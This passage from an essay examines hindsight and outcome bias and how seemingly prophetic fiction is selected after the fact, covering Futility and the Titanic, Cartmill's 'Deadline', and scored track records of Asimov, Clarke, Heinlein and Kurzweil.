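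Motives also affect judgements of foresight, because people want the world to be orderly and want to think well of themselves. Those who feel responsible for a failure often say nobody could have seen it coming, while bystanders are more likely to say they knew it all along. After Benjamin Netanyahu lost the Israeli election of 1999, his disappointed supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents. Readers of old fiction are nearly always bystanders, so they lose nothing by deciding that the danger was obvious.

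Some of the bias may be a by-product of learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 study in which Groß and colleagues found the bias even when people learned the true values of different objects from the ones they had judged, as long as the objects were of the same kind. The same people also made better estimates for new objects. If the bias does come from learning, people could not easily get rid of it without also losing some of that improvement.

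### Have other researchers found the same?

Many of Fischhoff's groups had only about 20 students, too few to give a reliable estimate of the effect. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment in which students tried to ignore the ending, with 890 participants, and found the bias. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, gives the average effect as a Cohen's d of 0.60. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. At 0.60, the average person who knows an outcome gives it a higher likelihood than about 73 per cent of people who do not know it.

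Chen and colleagues also repeated a 1977 experiment by Paul Slovic and Fischhoff, in which people who learned the first result of a scientific study were more confident that it would recur than people who only imagined getting it. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* reports an effect of 0.40 with 608 participants.

Seda and colleagues (2025), a Brazilian team, got a different result when they repeated the same Fischhoff experiment with 431 people, in a paper also titled *Hindsight Bias*. They had registered their plan in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing a convenient analysis after seeing the data. They found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not. When they pooled all the comparisons in an additional analysis, the effect was 0.12, which means that the average person who knows an outcome gives it a higher rating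 than only 55 per cent of those who do not. The interval they report around this figure, from 0.07 to 0.37, is oddly lopsided and may contain a misprint, so it would be unwise to rely on its excluding zero.

A small sample does not easily explain the failure. If the team divided the participants evenly among five groups, as Fischhoff's design suggests, the study would nearly always have detected an effect of 0.60, though it would usually have missed one of 0.12. Something about the people, the translation or the way they took the test probably made a difference, but what it was is unclear.

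FORRT lists a second failure, by Pinto in 2024, but this is probably another report of the study by Seda and colleagues. It has nearly the same subject, and its summary gives the main result in almost the same words. If the two were separate studies, the count would be two failures to one success.

The averages from larger collections of studies lie between the Brazilian result and that of Chen and colleagues. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham combined 122 studies in 1991 and found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a d of about 0.35. In 2004 Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies and found a d of 0.39. Both figures may be somewhat too high, because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published.

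In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff looked back on the work his earlier paper had started. He concluded that researchers had found the bias in many kinds of experiments and real settings, including medical diagnosis, patent decisions and safety engineering. He wrote mainly about studies he especially liked, so his article is a well-informed opinion rather than a neutral count.

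This evidence supports the second step of the argument about prophets, but only on average. People who know an outcome tend to overrate how foreseeable it was, usually by a modest amount, and some groups may not do so at all. The evidence doesn't justify dismissing an opinion merely because someone formed it after the event. An effect of ten percentage points could make a future that had seemed 10 per cent likely seem 20 per cent likely, but it could not by itself make readers see a prophecy in a story they had found absurd. Much of Forster's later fame must have another source, such as people picking out successes after the event. The students in these experiments, though, spent only a few minutes on events they had never heard of. The effect might be larger for people who have lived with the internet for thirty years, or smaller, because they remember a time without it.

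### Judging a decision by its result

People can know exactly how likely something was and still judge a decision unfairly. Suppose an operation has a 92 per cent chance of success and the patient dies. The death does not change the odds the surgeon faced, but many people will now think the surgeon made a poor decision. This is outcome bias, which distorts opinions about the quality of a decision, whereas hindsight bias distorts opinions about how likely or foreseeable the event was.

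In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether knowing the outcome changes how people judge a decision even when they are told the probabilities. In their first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His doctor decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

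In 44 per cent of all matched pairs, students rated the decision higher when it had turned out well, and in 9 per cent they rated it lower. In the rest they gave the same rating. Each student saw both versions of every case, and many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, so the experiment probably understated the effect.

An outcome can be fair evidence about a decision when we don't know what the decision-maker knew. A patient's death, for example, is some reason to suspect that the doctor overlooked something. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey told the students that they had all the information the decision-maker had. They also tested simple gambles, where there could be nothing more to know. In one, a man chose between $200 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. Students rated his thinking 7.5 on a scale from −30 to 30 when he gambled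 and won, and −6.5 when he gambled and lost. They even thought less of him for taking the certain $200 if they learned that the gamble would have paid off.

Baron and Hershey suggested that a bad result draws attention to the arguments against a decision. After a death, for example, the 8 per cent risk stands out. They found some support for this, but not enough to explain the whole effect.

A larger test replicated outcome bias. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave the heart case to 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. On average, they rated the doctor's decision 1.81 when the patient lived and 0.45 when he died, an effect size of 1.10. When a patient chose the operation himself, the effect size was 0.77. Both effects are well above the averages for hindsight bias, although they come from a single medical story.

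The two studies differ on whether people recognise outcome bias as a mistake. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether they should take the result into account, and seven said no. Most participants in the 2023 study thought they should, and only 44 thought they should not. Even those 44 rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96).

These experiments did not test how people judge novelists, but outcome bias could still help to make an author seem prophetic. Even readers who correctly judge how likely the harm was beforehand may think better of the author's reasoning just because the harm happened.

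### A flood in court

Courts have to judge precautions after an accident. Under American negligence law, a person or organisation is at fault for failing to take reasonable care, given what they could have known at the time. Judge Learned Hand's formula makes this more precise by treating a precaution as reasonable if its cost is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm.

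Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, based an experiment on this formula. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording, with slides, about a city that had built a drawbridge. If ice or loose boats blocked the river in winter, it could flood unless somebody raised the bridge. Hiring an operator each winter would cost $100,000 and a flood would cost $1,000,000, so the operator was worth hiring if the chance of a flood exceeded 10 per cent a year.

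Twenty-five of the students heard the evidence presented as a planning meeting, before any flood, and 6 of them (24 per cent) chose to hire the operator. Another 26 heard nearly the same testimony presented as a trial, after the city had decided against an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. They had to judge by the information available at the time of the decision, yet 15 of them (57.7 per cent) found the city at fault. The remaining 25 also heard the trial, but the judge warned them about hindsight and asked them to think of ways events could have gone differently. Fourteen of them (56 per cent) found the city at fault.

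Even a juror who ignored the instruction and used the flood to revise their estimate of the risk had little reason to decide differently. A meteorologist testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, or 8.3 per cent. Adding the year of the flood makes six in 61, or 9.8 per cent, which is still below the threshold.

Kamin and Rachlinski attribute the result to hindsight bias, and the students in the trials did give higher probabilities of a flood. But outcome bias may also have contributed. Students who wanted an operator before the flood put its probability at 15.9 per cent on average, not much lower than the 17.8 per cent given by those who blamed the city afterwards. Some may have decided that the city was at fault and then picked a number above 10. A trial, unlike a planning meeting, also encourages people to look for someone to blame.

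Judicial experience does not seem to remove hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes an experiment in which professional judges who knew that harm had occurred considered it more foreseeable and found negligence more often.

Yudkowsky argues that hindsight also makes precautions look cheaper than they were. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal had stiffened in the cold, and there had been warning signs about the seals. He writes that NASA, without knowing the accident was coming, would have had to act on every warning that looked equally serious to prevent it, which would have cost far more than repairing one seal. A reader of his essay objected that organisations do make mistakes that better planning would have caught, and that a criticism is not wrong just because hindsight bias could explain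 it. Both points are fair, and settling a particular case would require a list of the other warnings that looked as serious at the time.

### Being right and having good reason

Suppose a volcano has erupted in five of the last hundred years, at irregular intervals, and instruments show nothing unusual. Anna, a geologist, puts the chance of an eruption next year at 5 per cent. Ben says it will certainly erupt, because he saw it in a dream. The volcano erupts. Ben was right without good reason, while Anna gave the forecast that the evidence supported and was unlucky. If Ben had the same dream every year for a century, and the volcano kept erupting at the same rate, he would be wrong about 95 times.

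The eruption is some evidence that Ben's dreams reveal the future. It was certain if they do and had a 5 per cent chance if they do not, so the likelihood ratio is 20. Someone who had put the odds of such a gift at one in a million should now put them at about one in 50,000. Hindsight bias should make Ben's success less impressive to his neighbours, because if they come to believe that the eruption had been 15 per cent likely, the ratio falls to about 7. Outcome bias helps him, because it leads them to think better of how he arrived at his forecast.

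A reader cannot tell from a single success whether an author was perceptive or lucky, and so has to look at the author's reasons. Forster gave a reason when he suggested that people would settle for an imperfect picture on a screen. Molina and Rowland, the ozone chemists, fall somewhere between Anna and Ben, because they were right for good but incomplete reasons.

### What reduces the bias

Warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, according to Fischhoff's 2025 article. When he asked people to ignore the ending, the average gap fell only from 10.8 points to 9.2. In the flood trial, 57.7 per cent of students blamed the city without the judge's warning and 56 per cent did with it. Either difference could easily be due to chance. Kamin and Rachlinski list other methods that had failed by 1995, including urging people to try harder, making the task matter to them personally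 and paying them for unbiased answers.

Having people explain how something else could have happened helps more. In a study that Roese and Vohs describe, physicians read about a patient's symptoms, considered several diagnoses, such as alcohol withdrawal, brain injury and Alzheimer's disease, and then learned which one was correct. Those who had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been true showed less bias than the others, but still showed some. Roese and Vohs call this method consistently effective but give no average figure for how much it helps.

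The method probably works only if people have to state their reasons. The judge in the flood trial only asked the students to think of other possibilities, and Kamin and Rachlinski suspect that many of them never did. The successful studies required people to say or write something.

The method can also backfire. Someone who struggles to think of ten alternatives may conclude that the actual outcome was almost certain, so Roese and Vohs recommend two or three at most. An alternative that points to one satisfying cause can also make the outcome seem more inevitable, as when "If she had trained harder, she would have won" neatly explains a defeat.

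An admirer of Forster could try explaining why video calls might never have caught on. This is not difficult, because AT&T began selling a video telephone service in Pittsburgh in 1970 and found very few customers. For a long time, the evidence suggested that people did not want to be seen when they answered the telephone.

Expertise may not protect people from hindsight bias. The 1991 analysis of earlier studies found less bias among experts, but the 2004 analysis, which defined expertise more strictly, found no difference. Yudkowsky recommends writing predictions down in advance. A written forecast prevents people from misremembering what they predicted, though they may still feel that the event was bound to happen. It is too late to collect such forecasts for a book published in 1909, so the nearest substitute is what reviewers wrote before the outcome.

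The most thorough remedy is to keep the outcome from whoever is judging. The legal scholars David Wexler and Robert Schopp proposed dividing trials so that jurors would decide whether a precaution was reasonable before they learned what had happened. Kamin and Rachlinski thought this might be the only way to remove the bias completely, but that it would be very hard to arrange because jurors can guess that there has been an accident. It would be harder still with a famous prediction of the internet, since nearly every possible judge, including an AI system trained on later writing, already knows the outcome.

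## How prophets are picked out after the event

An author might look prophetic even to a reader without hindsight bias, because other people have already searched many stories for one that resembles the event. The most famous example is a short novel about a shipwreck.

### The *Titan* and the *Titanic*

In *Futility* (1898), by the American writer Morgan Robertson, the world's largest liner, the *Titan*, strikes an iceberg in the North Atlantic one April night and sinks. It carries too few lifeboats. The *Titanic*, also the world's largest liner and also short of lifeboats, struck an iceberg in the same ocean on 14 April 1912. The Library of Congress (2012) described Robertson's ship on its blog as "almost identical to the real one", but the resemblance is less impressive in a fuller comparison.

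| | *Titan* (1898 text) | *Titanic* |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 800 feet | 882.5 feet |
| Displacement | 45,000 tons | 52,000 tons |
| Engines | 40,000 horsepower | 46,000 horsepower |
| Speed at collision | 25 knots | 22.5 knots |
| Propellers | 3 | 3 |
| Watertight compartments | 19 | 16 |
| Lifeboats | 24, with room for 500 people | 20, with room for about 1,180 |
| Voyage | Third return trip, from New York | Maiden voyage, to New York |
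| Weather | Fog | Clear |
| Collision | Ran up a slope of ice and fell on her side | Scraped along the iceberg |
| Survivors | 13 | 705 |

The wreck is also only one episode in the book. Hind's *Premonitions of the Titanic Disaster* reproduces extracts from a 2021 study by Terry Keefe, who points out that the wreck comes just over a third of the way through a story of love and money. The *Titan* cuts a sailing ship in half before it hits the iceberg, and the hero later kills a polar bear with a penknife.

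Some retellings make Robertson's *Titan* more like the *Titanic* than it was in his story. Fargo writes in *Morgan Andrew Robertson (1861-1915)* that the *Titan* left Southampton on her maiden voyage, which is true only of the *Titanic*.

When Robertson's novel came out again in 1912, changes to the *Titan*'s specifications made her a worse match for the *Titanic*. Martin Gardner, a critic of claims about the paranormal, compared the texts for his book *The Wreck of the Titanic Foretold?* (1986). He found that the 1912 edition raised the ship's displacement to 70,000 tons and her engines to 75,000 horsepower. The original figures were both about 13 per cent below the *Titanic*'s, while the new ones were 35 and 63 per cent above, respectively. Robertson may have wanted his imaginary ship to stay larger and more powerful than the real ones. A new ending, in which the hero hears from the woman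 he once loved, has nothing to do with the wreck. The London edition of 1912 apparently kept the 1898 text, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Robertson, Morgan*. The resemblance was therefore already there in 1898, and it needs some explanation other than later revision.

### What a sailor could work out

Robertson had spent nearly ten years in the merchant marine and was careful about technical accuracy. Mental Floss' *The Novel That (Seemingly) Predicted the 'Titanic' Disaster* quotes an April 1897 report in *The Practical Engineer* that he could have read. According to the report, the White Star Line, which later owned the *Titanic*, had ordered a steamer called the *Oceanic*, 704 feet long, with three propellers, at least 45,000 horsepower and a reported speed of 27 knots. The finished ship was 705 feet long in 1899 and for a time the largest in the world, as The Engineer's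 *September 1899* records. Robertson's *Titan* was only about 95 feet longer. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Futility* (2017) notes that the race to build bigger and faster Atlantic liners interested the public, so he had good reason to expect the next ship to be longer.

The name *Titan* is less of a coincidence than it seems. White Star already had a *Britannic*, a *Teutonic* and a *Majestic*, and in 1892 the *New York Times* mentioned a planned *Gigantic*. Gardner thought the company was bound to choose *Titanic* eventually, and that Robertson thought of the name first and dropped the last two letters to avoid pointing at White Star.

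Icebergs were a familiar danger, and March, April and May were the worst months for them. In April 1897, the year before the novel appeared, the French ship *Vaillant* hit one off Newfoundland and 78 people died. A writer who picked one of the three worst months at random would have had a one in three chance of choosing April. The shortage of lifeboats was even more predictable. British rules set the number of boats by a ship's tonnage, not by how many people she carried. When the *Titanic* sank, 33 of the 39 British liners of more than 10,000 tons had too few lifeboat places for everyone aboard. A novelist who accurately described one of these 39 liners, chosen at random, would have had about an 85 per cent chance of matching the *Titanic* on this point.

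Once Robertson had decided to sink the biggest liner afloat with an iceberg, most of the other details followed. Multiplying the chances of all these details together, as if he had guessed each one separately, would therefore be a mistake.

Robertson told a poet who wrote to him that he had written the novel "with no idea of being a prophet", but then suggested that creative workers enter a half-sleeping, telepathic state in which they tap unknown facts.

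### Many stories and loose matches

Anyone looking for a prophet can choose from every story ever published, and Robertson alone wrote more than 200. In one of them, "Beyond the Spectrum", Japanese forces make a surprise attack on the American navy near Hawaii, which Mental Floss treats as another apparent case of precognition. Gizmodo's *The Novella That Predicted the Wreck of the Titanic* highlights the same story's ultraviolet searchlight, which has effects like those of atomic weapons. Robertson's admirers say less about "The Submarine Destroyer" (1905), in which a warship that deflects torpedoes lets America force Japan to take back its emigrants.

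Other writers had also described liners sinking. A week before the *Titanic* sank, an American magazine published "The White Ghost of Disaster" by Mayn Clew Garnett, a pseudonym of Thornton Jenkins Hains, whose career had suffered after two murder trials that ended in acquittal. In the story, an 800-foot liner steams on despite ice warnings and hits an iceberg off Newfoundland at 22.5 knots. That matches the *Titanic*'s speed, which Robertson missed by 2.5 knots, but Hains's ship sinks in 15 minutes and the *Titanic* took nearly three hours. Newspapers reprinted the story, and an advertisement credited its author with "the shivery powers of a seer". Smithsonian magazine's *Twice Accused of Murder, This Writer Later Foresaw the Sinking* calls it "little more than a footnote" today. Perhaps it would be better known if Hains had given his ship a name closer to *Titanic* than *Admiral*. One newspaper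 accused him of copying Robertson. If he did, the two stories should not count as separate successes.

People who look for resemblances can also overlook the better warning. In 1886 the English editor W. T. Stead published a story about a steamer that sinks with too few lifeboats, and added a note that this "will take place if liners are sent to sea short of boats". The note is a warning in the strict sense, and it identifies a main reason so many people, including Stead, died in 1912. Keefe finds that the story bears "strikingly little relation" to the *Titanic* disaster, which is true of its plot. Robertson's melodrama gets the credit instead because it matches the ship, the name and the ice.

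People looking for a match can also choose how close it has to be. Keefe collected 201 alleged premonitions of the sinking from five writers on the subject. Most were dreams, visions and remarks rather than stories. The writers disagreed about which cases were good. George Behe rated 35 of his own cases "probable", but Bertrand Méheust gave only two of those his top mark of three stars.

Science fiction magazines of the 1930s were full of death rays, and lasers can now serve as weapons. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls this "rather a dubious vindication". The writers were right if any beam that does damage counts as a death ray, but by that standard a microwave or X-ray weapon would also have proved them right. They have so far been wrong if the ray must kill soldiers across a battlefield.

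The claim that the American designer Buckminster Fuller predicted Bitcoin, the digital currency, rests on little more than two words, "wealth" and "energy". The software engineer Dan Luu checked the interview behind the claim. In it, Fuller said that there would one day be a realistic accounting system for wealth, that wealth was really energy, and that it could only increase because energy cannot disappear. Bitcoin's computers use a lot of energy, and its owners hope it will hold its value. But the energy is used up rather than stored, the number of coins has a fixed limit, and a coin's value can fall sharply. In the same interview, Fuller predicted that people would travel by radio, because atoms and radio waves both have frequencies. Luu found no prediction of Fuller's that had come true. He also observed that poor forecasters often pick out a few vague successes themselves and use them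 to sell their next predictions.

### An illustrative calculation

Picking out stories after the event can make writers look prescient even if none of them has any foresight. Suppose, for illustration, that writers have described 6,000 fictional disasters, and that each has a 1 in 500 chance of loosely matching some later event by luck. We should then expect 12 matches (6,000 ÷ 500). If the stories are independent, the chance of no match at all is 0.998 to the power of 6,000, or about six in a million.

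Now suppose that 1 per cent of these disasters, or 60, come from real insight into a danger, and that those match ten times as often as the others, 1 time in 50 rather than 1 in 500. The 60 should produce 1.2 matches (60 ÷ 50), and the other 5,940 should produce 11.88 (5,940 ÷ 500). Insight would then account for about 9 per cent of the 13.08 expected matches.

On these assumptions, a match makes it about nine times as probable that the author had insight, but the probability that the author was just lucky is still ten in eleven. Other assumptions give very different answers.

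| Assumptions | Insightful stories | Matches by luck | Matches with insight | Expected matches (luck, insight) | Chance that a match shows insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 60 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 | 11.9, 1.2 | 9% |
| Looser standard | 60 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 25 | 118.8, 2.4 | 2% |
| Stricter standard | 60 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100 | 1.2, 0.6 | 34% |
| Insight rarer | 6 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 | 12.0, 0.1 | 1% |
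| Insight commoner | 600 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 | 10.8, 12.0 | 53% |

A stricter standard helps only if it removes a larger share of the lucky matches than of the insightful ones. If it made both ten times rarer, the chance that a match reflects insight would stay at 9 per cent. The number of stories doesn't change that figure either. With 600 disasters instead of 6,000, we should expect only 1.3 matches, but each would still have a 9 per cent chance of reflecting insight. A large pool matters because it makes some matches nearly certain, so the existence of one doesn't show that its author had insight. Writing many stories also raises a single author's chance of a lucky match. Someone who wrote 200 fictional disasters, each with a 1 in 500 chance of a lucky match, would have about a one in three chance of at least one.

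Real stories are not independent, because writers copy each other and share the same fears. The expected number of matches is still 12, but they come in clusters. After the Titanic hit an iceberg in 1912, Robertson and Hains came to be seen as prophets, and so did the poet Celia Thaxter, who had written about an iceberg sinking a steamer decades before.

### Matches too good to be luck

A chance of 1 in 500 is arguably far too high for Robertson's novel, since few imaginary ships share a real one's approximate name and size and also sink the same way. Gardner himself called the novel the "single most impressive example of seeming precognition" of any disaster. A detailed story that comes true is harder to attribute to chance than a vague one, but only if we also count the details it got wrong. In Robertson's story, these include the fog, the slope of ice and the 13 survivors, which count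 as much as the correct month of April.

Even if the match was not luck, it need not show unusual foresight, because ordinary knowledge would also explain it. Robertson understood how companies built and ran large liners, and he reasoned soundly about them in the novel. The *Titan*'s owners think she cannot sink, so they give her as few lifeboats as the law allows and order her to steam at full speed through fog. Their confidence creates much of the danger. This is insight of a kind, but many other sailors presumably had it too, and Stead had made the point about lifeboats twelve years earlier.

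A story that explains how a harm will come about is less likely to come true by luck than one that only describes the result, because the explanation can be wrong even if the harm occurs. Nevil Shute's novel *No Highway* (1948) is about an airliner whose tail is liable to break off because repeated stress has weakened the metal. Several aircraft crashed from metal fatigue soon afterwards. In the best-known cases, the Comet jets of 1954, the cabin failed rather than the tail, but the cause was the one Shute had described. He had been an aeronautical engineer for many years. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction concludes that when the genre is right the explanation is "not magic, just good research".

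### Testing a story about a bomb

To judge whether a story showed foresight, people should decide what counts as a match before comparing the story with the event. They should then apply the same standard to all comparable stories and count the failures as well as the successes. Researchers have done this with whole bodies of predictions, but it can also improve the judgement of a single story.

Cleve Cartmill's "Deadline" is a good case to examine because it has a great reputation and letters show where its ideas came from. It appeared in the American magazine *Astounding Science-Fiction* in March 1944, seventeen months before the bombing of Hiroshima. In the story, an agent of the Seilla goes behind the lines of the Sixa ("Allies" and "Axis" spelled backwards) to destroy their atomic bomb. Military investigators soon visited the magazine's editor, John W. Campbell. The story "made sf fans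 enormously proud", according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Cartmill, Cleve*.

Ideally the standard should come from somebody who did not yet know about Hiroshima, and the wartime censors supply a crude one. According to *Beyond "Deadline"* (New York Review of Science Fiction, 2017), in June 1943 they asked some 13,000 newspapers, along with radio stations, not to mention atomic energy, uranium and various related subjects. By September 1944, staff of the Manhattan Project, which was building the bomb, had listed 77 violations. "Deadline" touched on the forbidden subjects, but so did a Superman newspaper strip of April 1945 in which the hero walks smiling out of the beam of an atom-smasher, and the censors asked for that to stop as well. Official alarm therefore showed that the subject was secret, but it did not show whether the author had described it correctly.

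A better standard would be a bomb that gets its force from a chain reaction in uranium-235, the form of uranium used at Hiroshima. This standard could have been set before the event, because in 1941 the *New York Times* had reported a science writer's claims about a ten-pound bomb of that material. H. G. Wells's atomic bombs of 1914 don't meet it, because they contain an invented element and go on exploding. Robert Heinlein's "Solution Unsatisfactory" (1941) doesn't either, because its weapon is radioactive dust. Albert Leffingwell's thriller *The Last Secret*, published within weeks of "Deadline", has the right uranium and even the American research effort, but the German weapon turns out to be a ray that scours the earth. Of these four works, only "Deadline" meets the standard, but they are far from a full count, because atomic weapons had been appearing in books, films, comic strips and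 magazines for decades.

"Deadline" passes because Campbell supplied its science, not because of luck. He had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and followed everything published on the subject. In August 1943 he wrote to Cartmill that researchers had found ways to separate uranium-235, and he answered each request for more detail. Cartmill's hero repeats the explanations almost word for word. Cartmill first told the investigators that nobody had given him any scientific facts, but later showed them the letters. Experts at the project's uranium plant in Tennessee decided that the information might well be public, but that collecting it in one place was dangerous.

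Two of Campbell's acquaintances, questioned while the atomic bomb was still secret, disagreed about the story. An engineer at Bell Labs called it "childish" and "utterly fantastic", while the science fiction writer Will Jenkins thought it "quite accurate". Futility Closet's *The Cleve Cartmill Affair* (2010) quotes the story's description of its bomb, which has cast-iron hemispheres, cadmium, beryllium and a small explosive charge. Both opinions had some basis, since most of Cartmill's design was fanciful, but the Hiroshima bomb also used a conventional explosive to bring its uranium together.

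Campbell also got the largest question in the physics wrong. He told Cartmill that the explosion might set off the surrounding matter and blow a piece of a continent off the planet. In the story, the Seilla have a bomb but refuse to use it for fear of what it would do, whereas the real Allies dropped two.

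## What full records of long-range predictions show

One way to avoid picking out successes after the event is to choose the people first and then score everything they predicted. In 2022 Arb Research, a small consultancy, did this for Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, commissioned the study. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and a common reply was that people are bad at predicting the distant future. Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he searched online for "Big Three", a phrase he vaguely remembered, and took the names that came up. This method was crude, but it kept him from choosing writers because their predictions had come true.

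### Three science fiction writers

Arb collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three authors' nonfiction, and searched them for predictions related to technology. It left out their fiction, so the study doesn't measure how well their stories predicted the future. Heinlein's story about radioactive dust, for example, doesn't count for or against him.

The scorers gave a prediction 2 points if it was unambiguously right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was unambiguously wrong. Graders have since used the same scale on a scenario about AI. The scorers also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5. A prediction got 1 if it was already generally known at the time, 2 if it was the expert consensus, 3 if it was speculative but followed a trend, 4 if it went beyond the trend or was oddly detailed, and 5 if it was "prescient", with no trend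 to go on. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assumed the author was looking as far ahead as in his dated predictions.

The table shows how many predictions were right, out of those the scorers could call right or wrong. All the predictions were made at least 30 years ahead.

| Predictions | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23 of 52 (44%) | 129 of 277 (47%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
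| About what technology could do | 11 of 15 (73%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Difficult (rated 4 or 5) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |
| Difficult, about technology and dated | 5 of 6 (83%) | 6 of 11 (55%) | 0 of 1 |
| Ambiguous or near misses, left out of the first row | 14 | 48 | 7 |

Asimov's 83 per cent is striking but is based on only six predictions. Clarke, oddly, did better on difficult predictions than on the rest. This may be chance, since only 24 of his were difficult. But the scorers knew what had happened, and people normally call a prediction "prescient" only if it came true, so some predictions may have got a high difficulty rating because they were correct. Hindsight bias would have had the opposite effect, by making correct predictions look easy. Either way, the ratings don't reliably measure how hard a prediction was when the author made it.

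One of Asimov's best-known successes shows the difficulty. In 1964 he wrote that by 2014 people would see the person they were telephoning, and would also use the screen "for studying documents and photographs and reading passages from books". Karnofsky thinks this prediction would have been impressive even if made in 2004. Gizmodo points to dozens of predictions of videophones from the 1950s and 1960s, so seeing the caller was as common an idea as Forster's glowing plate, though reading a book on a telephone was much less common. In the same set of predictions, Asimov expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

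### Why Karnofsky and Luu disagree

Karnofsky concluded that the record was fine. He judged Asimov impressive, Clarke fairly solid and Heinlein bad, and the three together perhaps mediocre but far from hopeless. Dan Luu reached nearly the opposite conclusion about futurists in general, and criticised Karnofsky's use of the Arb study.

Luu and Karnofsky were partly assessing different people. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, many of whom are famous for predicting things, and found that the most accurate of those with enough clear predictions to score was right 10 per cent of the time. Karnofsky assessed the Big Three science fiction writers, who were famous for entertaining stories. Luu accepted that these writers would still score well above the futurists under stricter marking, so the two disagree less on this point than it appears from their verdicts. Neither group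 is a fair sample of people who think about the future. Professional futurists may be rewarded for boldness, while a science fiction writer whose ideas had aged very badly might not have stayed among the Big Three.

Luu also objected that Arb had scored vague claims as right. One was a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport too predictable to be interesting, in which Luu could find no prediction. Others said only that something "may well" happen, or that an existing problem, such as pollution, would get worse. If 8 of Asimov's 23 successes were excluded as too vague, for example, his success rate would fall from 44 per cent to 34 per cent (15 of 44).

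Karnofsky left out every prediction that scored 1, which included both near misses and ambiguous predictions. Luu would leave out only the ambiguous ones and count the near misses as misses. If every prediction that scored 1 were counted as a miss, the rates would be 35 per cent for Asimov, 40 per cent for Clarke and 28 per cent for Heinlein. Luu's rule would give rates between these and Karnofsky's, because some of those predictions were ambiguous.

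Even people who agree on the rule may apply it differently. Heinlein predicted that a giant electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent. Arb scored this as right, apparently because of autopilots and a military command aircraft. When a reader objected, Arb agreed to change the score to ambiguous, but the reader replied that the prediction was a complete miss.

All this lowers the rates but does not bring them near zero. Whether a third or so is a good result depends on how likely such predictions were to come true, and nobody asked well-informed people in 1964 how likely they thought Asimov's were. Most specific statements about life fifty years ahead are false, so a coin toss is the wrong comparison. Asimov did very well if one in ten comparable ideas from the period came true, but badly if half of them did. Karnofsky admits that there is no clear benchmark and asks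 readers to judge the predictions for themselves.

Karnofsky then argued that forecasts of advanced AI deserve more trust than these casual remarks, because researchers have surveyed hundreds of experts, spent thousands of hours on reports and practised giving probabilities. Luu replied that a probability is only as good as the understanding behind it, and that a long report may still depend on one guessed number. The Arb study can't settle this, because it did not test whether more careful forecasts do better. It does count against the view Karnofsky set out to answer, that all predictions about the distant future are worthless.

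### Kurzweil's many scores

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 86 per cent of his predictions were right. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who had founded an institution with him, repeated this figure, saying that 115 of 147 predictions were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Luu graded the Wikipedia list cited in Diamandis's article and found 4 correct predictions out of 59, or 7 per cent.

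The two figures don't cover exactly the same predictions, but this explains only part of the gap. Luu counted 7 correct out of 62, with a few doubtful cases included. If those 62 were among the 147, and all the other 85 were correct, that would make 92 out of 147, or 63 per cent. The rest of the gap, up to 86 per cent, must come from the judges disagreeing about some of the same predictions. Luu marked predictions as written. For example, Kurzweil had expected telephones that translate between languages in the early 2000s, and Luu counted this as a miss because nothing of the kind worked well by 2010. Phones that translate calls went on sale in 2024, so a judge who cares less about dates might call it a success.

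In two other projects, volunteers graded predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. According to Karnofsky, they rated about as many of the predictions for 2009 true or weakly true as false or weakly false. For 2019, false or weakly false predictions outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one, and 52 per cent of all the predictions were rated false rather than weakly false.

Luu objected that the percentages for 2019 came from adding up all the volunteers' votes, though many volunteers had skipped questions. When Luu instead averaged the votes on each of the 105 predictions, only 3 came out as true, or about 3 per cent, compared with 12 per cent of the votes. This is a fair criticism of the 12 per cent, but averaging pulls scores towards the middle whenever the volunteers disagree, so fewer predictions count as either true or flatly false. By Luu's method, 32 were flatly false,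 or 30 per cent, compared with 52 per cent of the votes. Kurzweil's record for 2019 looks poor by either method, though it is hard to say how poor.

### One hundred innovations by the year 2000

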